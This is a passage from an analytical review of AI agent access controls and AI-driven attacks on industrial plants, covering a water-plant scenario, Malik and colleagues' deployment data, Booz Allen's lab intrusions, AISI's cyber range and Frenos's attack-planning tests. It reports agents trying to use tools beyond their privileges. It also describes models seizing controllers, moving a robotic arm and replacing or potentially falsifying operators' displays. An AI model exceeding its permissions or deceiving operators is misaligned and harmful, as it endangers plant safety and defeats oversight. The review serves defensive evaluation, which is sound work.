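| Platform | The requester belongs to the required security group | The agent is in the registry |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the device proxy | The agent may query the historian copy but not the PLC |
| Function | It may look up a device but not change its configuration | It may propose a setpoint but not an alarm limit |
| Parameter | The layer refuses any value that names a production environment | The dose must be between 1.6 and 2.2 mg/L for one approval |
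| Context | Only during an active incident, and on at most ten devices | Only while Dana's delegation is valid |

The rules let agents write to some monitoring and office systems. Agents can read from core platform systems, and from network devices through a proxy, but cannot write to either. No agent may connect to a device directly, and a human operator may do so only with break-glass access.

When an agent works out how to fix a fault, it runs a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. A water-plant playbook might raise the chlorine dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre, wait 30 minutes and check the reading. Text planted in an incident report could still lead an agent to choose the wrong playbook, or to run the right one at the wrong time, but it could not make the agent send a device a command that no engineer had written.

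Configuration changes require elevated access, which lasts at most eight hours and which agents can get only through a playbook. Several people must approve each of the riskiest writes to production systems, and agents cannot start the approval process. Malik and colleagues justify this by arguing that an unpredictable actor should never be able to authorize its own high-risk operations. That is a good reason to stop agents from approving requests, but a weaker one to stop them from opening requests that only people can approve, as the water plant lets them do for setpoint changes.

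A central team managed the access rules until the fourth month, when the teams that own each tool took over writing them. These teams keep the rules in a shared repository, where another reviewer has to approve every edit. After the switch, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Approved edits take effect within 30 seconds, which helps when a rule is blocking urgent work. Mistaken edits take effect just as quickly, though, and the paper acknowledges that some of the teams may lack the security expertise to spot them.

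### What eight months of records can support

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues found no unauthorized writes. The system blocked all 47 detected attempts by agents to exceed their privileges, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Authorization checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% took 8.1 milliseconds or less. That delay would be harmless in a water plant, where approvers need several minutes anyway.

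The other results need more caution because the company is reporting on its own system. That system also runs a cloud network, whose equipment can work with modern identity checks, unlike the water plant's PLC.

The 47 blocked attempts also include only those that were detected. If the system detects an attempt by refusing it, a successful attempt would never be counted. Even if the count is complete, 47 blocks in 47 independent trials would leave a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the share of attempts that succeed. The trials were probably not independent, since one badly written prompt could have produced a dozen similar attempts that the same rule blocked.

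Malik and colleagues also write that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the models hallucinated abilities. Forty-seven attempts in eight months is about six a month for the whole fleet, so the figure probably leaves out many ordinary refusals. Refusals became less frequent over time. Malik and colleagues attribute this to agents learning their boundaries, but engineers correcting the rules or users asking for different things could have had the same effect.

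A finding of "no unauthorized writes" does not rule out harmful ones. If an agent picked the wrong playbook and the playbook disrupted a network, every write would still have been authorized. The paper does not report how many playbook runs were mistakes. It also does not compare these agents with agents working without the controls, so readers cannot tell how many harmful writes the controls prevented.

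The paper's figures for daily activity are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, the agents and playbooks process thousands of operations a day, but a results table lists 450 agent operations a day. The deployment description lists 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs in a "measurement period" of unstated length. If that period is the full eight months, playbooks ran about six times a day, and each run would have to include more than 250 operations to bring the daily total to 2,000. This is possible if every small query counts as an operation, but the paper never defines the term. The total matters because refusing 0.3% of legitimate operations would mean one or two mistaken refusals a day at 450 operations, and six at 2,000.

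Malik and colleagues describe their deployment's design for two-person approval but report no results, such as how often people used it, how long it took or how many requests they rejected. They do report that an agent can act only while the person who delegated to it has an active session, so it may be unable to help with a fault at night. The water plant has the same problem.

### AI models as intruders in an industrial laboratory

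The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested the opposite situation, in which AI models attack a plant, and published its findings on 6 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the firm used an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a factory. The laboratory had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models received the network's address ranges and some general directions, but no engineering documents.

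The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. In one, a model broke through the perimeter and was working in the control zone just over 16 minutes later. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it. A third scenario ended with a model replacing what the control-room screens displayed.

These outcomes are evidence about the water plant's controls only to the extent that the laboratory had them. It did have corporate, intermediate and production zones, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), which reports that firewalls and network separation delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. In other cases the models looked for a different method or route. The published accounts do not list the permitted paths between the zones, so it is unclear whether the models crossed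 a strict boundary or used an opening that a careful engineer would have closed.

Identity checks were weak. The models relied mostly on default passwords and on the devices' protocols, which often did not authenticate the sender. Neither account mentions a workload identity like those SPIRE issues.

People approved the models' actions to keep the experiment safe. The models had to pause for a human decision before each exploit and before anything that could have a physical effect. The human was not acting as a plant operator deciding whether a command made sense, so the exercise provides no evidence for or against two-person approval in a plant. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the 16 minutes include the time the model spent waiting for those decisions.

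A single SCADA gateway in the laboratory held open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC that the models had identified, so whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to all of them. The water plant's change gateway is a similar target, but an intruder there would gain much less because the firewall behind it allows writes to only one setpoint on one PLC, and the PLC caps the value.

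A model noted that the access used to take over the screens would also let it send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' displays. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this ability and that the test did not show a real operator being deceived. If an intruder could falsify the displays, Omar might check a proposed dose against a false reading, and Ruth's hand-tested sample would be the only evidence in the approval that the intruder could not alter over the network.

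Some simple protections worked for a time. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a switch set to local control prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Plants already have many such switches. An operator can leave one in the local position when nobody needs remote access, but this would also stop the change gateway from adjusting the equipment.

InfoCom reports that Booz Allen calls the results preliminary and expects the effects at a real site to depend on its layout, equipment and mechanical safeguards. The firm chose the environment and the objectives, and it did not name the two models it used. The attacks succeeded in all eight scenarios, which shows that they were possible in that laboratory but not how often they would succeed elsewhere. The firm also did not repeat the scenarios after removing the default passwords or adding authentication, so the results do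 not show how much those fixes would help.

A plant's own agent starts inside the perimeter, unlike the laboratory's models, which started outside it. The dosing agent doesn't need tools for running code or scanning a network to propose a chlorine dose. If it has either kind of tool and runs on a similarly capable model, engineers should plan for it to find any forgotten path between the zones.

### A hardened company network

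The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models against a much better defended network. Its range, called Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing commercial research and contains no industrial plant. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrative control of the research network in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find.

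The result qualifies the advice to give a plant its own Active Directory forest, the outermost boundary in Microsoft's directory system. Zero Energy had three separate forests, for the corporate, management and research networks, and the models still reached the third. Separate forests are still worthwhile, but a plant should not treat them as a complete barrier.

The attack took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. A security team might have noticed it in that time, but the range had only automated protection on its computers and no team to respond. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards and switched off one of Windows' main protections for credentials, which did not work well on the simulated machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn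 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

An unintentionally misconfigured router in the range also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the outward-facing ones. AISI had built the range with a specialist security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security architecture. A small waterworks is unlikely to configure its boundaries more carefully than they did, which is a good reason to test all 30 paths between its zones.

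### Attack plans that nobody carried out

Frenos, a company that sells OT security products, tested ten AI models on planning attacks against simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests, of which only 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan. Another 13,884 were single decisions, and 576 were simulated runs.

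The 90% in the headline refers to the three best commercial models, whose plans Frenos judged workable in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the rate was 36.2% for the best foreign model and 5.2% for the best American one.

The models worked from information that Frenos supplied, and their plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access the models did not have. A plan that assumes access to the control zone may look workable but fail at the first firewall. The study is therefore better evidence of how much expertise an attacker now needs than of how well a plant's boundaries hold.

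### A simulated factory with adaptive defences

Ghanem, who proposed the safe-action catalogue, tested the rest of his design in a simulated factory with 120 employees. Its OT network had 74 devices, including 12 PLCs, and used zones and conduits. His software watches the network and proposes changes to its defences, such as recording a supplier's remote session or requiring a stricter login.

The software cannot see directly whether an intruder is present, so it keeps a set of probabilities, called a belief, about hidden conditions such as whether an intruder controls the engineering workstation. Each new observation updates the belief. Suppose the software starts with a 2% probability that somebody has stolen a supplier's password. It then sees a login at an odd hour, which is ten times as likely if the password is stolen. The probability rises to about 17%. If it next sees an equally suspicious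 and independent sign, such as programming software running when no maintenance is due, the probability rises to 67%. An alarm that considered each sign separately might ignore both. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Ghanem.)

The software learns by trial and error in simulation which response to choose for each belief. After each step it receives a score:

score = risk reduction + resilience gain − operating cost − cost of changing − cost of false alarms − safety penalty

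The safety penalty only influences training, so the design still relies on the safety shield to block dangerous responses.

Ghanem simulated 1,000 attack episodes and compared his design with three simpler strategies. The attacker used AI to write a convincing maintenance message, stole an engineer's password, opened a remote session, moved through the network and tried to write to a PLC.

| Strategy | Attacks that affected the process | Average time to detect | Average time to contain | False alarms a day |
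|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed controls | 24.7% | 196 min | 310 min | 9 |
| Fixed controls with extra monitoring at key points | 13.1% | 134 min | 220 min | 13 |
| Controls that tighten when an alert passes a threshold | 7.1% | 86 min | 145 min | 22 |
| Ghanem's adaptive design | 3.3% | 51 min | 90 min | 11 |

Ghanem emphasizes that his design cut successful attacks by 86.6% compared with the existing controls. Simple threshold rules achieved most of that reduction, lowering the attack success rate from 24.7% to 7.1%. Adding learning lowered the rate by another 3.8 percentage points and halved the false alarms. For a plant with few security staff, having fewer false alarms may be the more valuable gain.

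He also combined analysts' work, storage, computing and network delay into a burden score out of 100. His design scored 36, the threshold rules 44 and the existing controls 22. The weights reflect a site's priorities, so a plant that can add computers more easily than analysts might get a different ranking.

These simulation results depend on reliable data from the gateways and workstations, but in Booz Allen's laboratory the models became harder to notice once they used the devices' own protocols and connections the network already trusted. A belief built on missing or false data could stay low throughout an attack. Ghanem also assumes that the training scenarios are representative, so the 3.3% might not hold against an attacker who behaves differently.

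The average times leave out episodes in which nobody detected or contained the attack, so a strategy that missed the hardest attacks could appear faster than one that caught them late. The simulation also measures time from the attacker's first action, whereas Booz Allen's 16 minutes began at the perimeter, so the two cannot be compared directly. Still, a defence that takes 90 minutes to contain an attack could be too slow against an intruder who crosses the plant network in a quarter of an hour.

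All four strategies in the simulation used zones and required human approval before blocking critical traffic, so the results do not measure the effect of either. The adaptive design changed monitoring, logins and decoys together, so the results also do not isolate the effect of the stricter logins.

### Surveys of agent use

ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that 58% of 105 US federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers said their agencies had deployed or were piloting AI agents. Only 28% were highly confident that they could field agents securely, and 22% had not settled who would be accountable if an agent caused a security incident. The respondents work in government offices as well as on infrastructure, so the 58% does not give an estimate for power or water companies.

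Respondents to the same April 2026 survey also named what they saw as the two biggest obstacles to zero trust in OT. In Booz Allen's (2026) summary, old systems that cannot support modern security controls appear to have come first, at 56%, ahead of divided responsibility among IT, OT and outside operators, at 44%. The water plant's PLC is an example of the first obstacle.

The SANS survey of industrial sites found that 26% of operational AI deployments could write to control systems. However, that figure covers operational AI in general, and an agent that plans its own steps poses a different risk from a small model that adjusts a motor.

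### Which controls each study tested

The four main studies had different combinations of controls, and most did not measure what those controls achieved.

| Study | Identity checks | Zones | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Agent and person, on every request | Corporate and production systems separate; devices behind a proxy | Several people for the riskiest writes; no results reported |
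| Booz Allen's exercise | Default passwords; many devices without authentication | Corporate, intermediate and production | Only as a safety rule for the attacking models |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Central login and a separate workstation for administrators | Three networks with separate directories | None; no staff responded to the attack |
| Ghanem | Existing access control, with stricter logins when suspicion rises | The same in all four strategies | The same in all four strategies |

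None of these studies measures workload identity, trust zones and two-person approval together in an industrial plant, and none reports on a utility or manufacturer whose agents work under two-person approval.

Their results also cannot be averaged into one estimate, because they measure different things. Microsoft's records show whether staff can work under strict access rules for months, and how often the rules interfere with that work. The records contain few known attacks, and a company cannot remove the controls from a live network to see what difference they make. Booz Allen and AISI supplied determined attackers, and a single success is enough to disprove a claim that a network is impenetrable. A simulation can repeat an attack a thousand times and change one defence at a time, but its author decides how the attacker behaves and what the defenders can see.

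A test bench with a spare PLC could combine some of these strengths. Testers could run the same attacks with all three controls in place, then with each control switched off in turn. The identity and zone tests could run overnight without staff. The approval tests would take far longer, because real operators would have to judge enough requests for their occasional misses to show.
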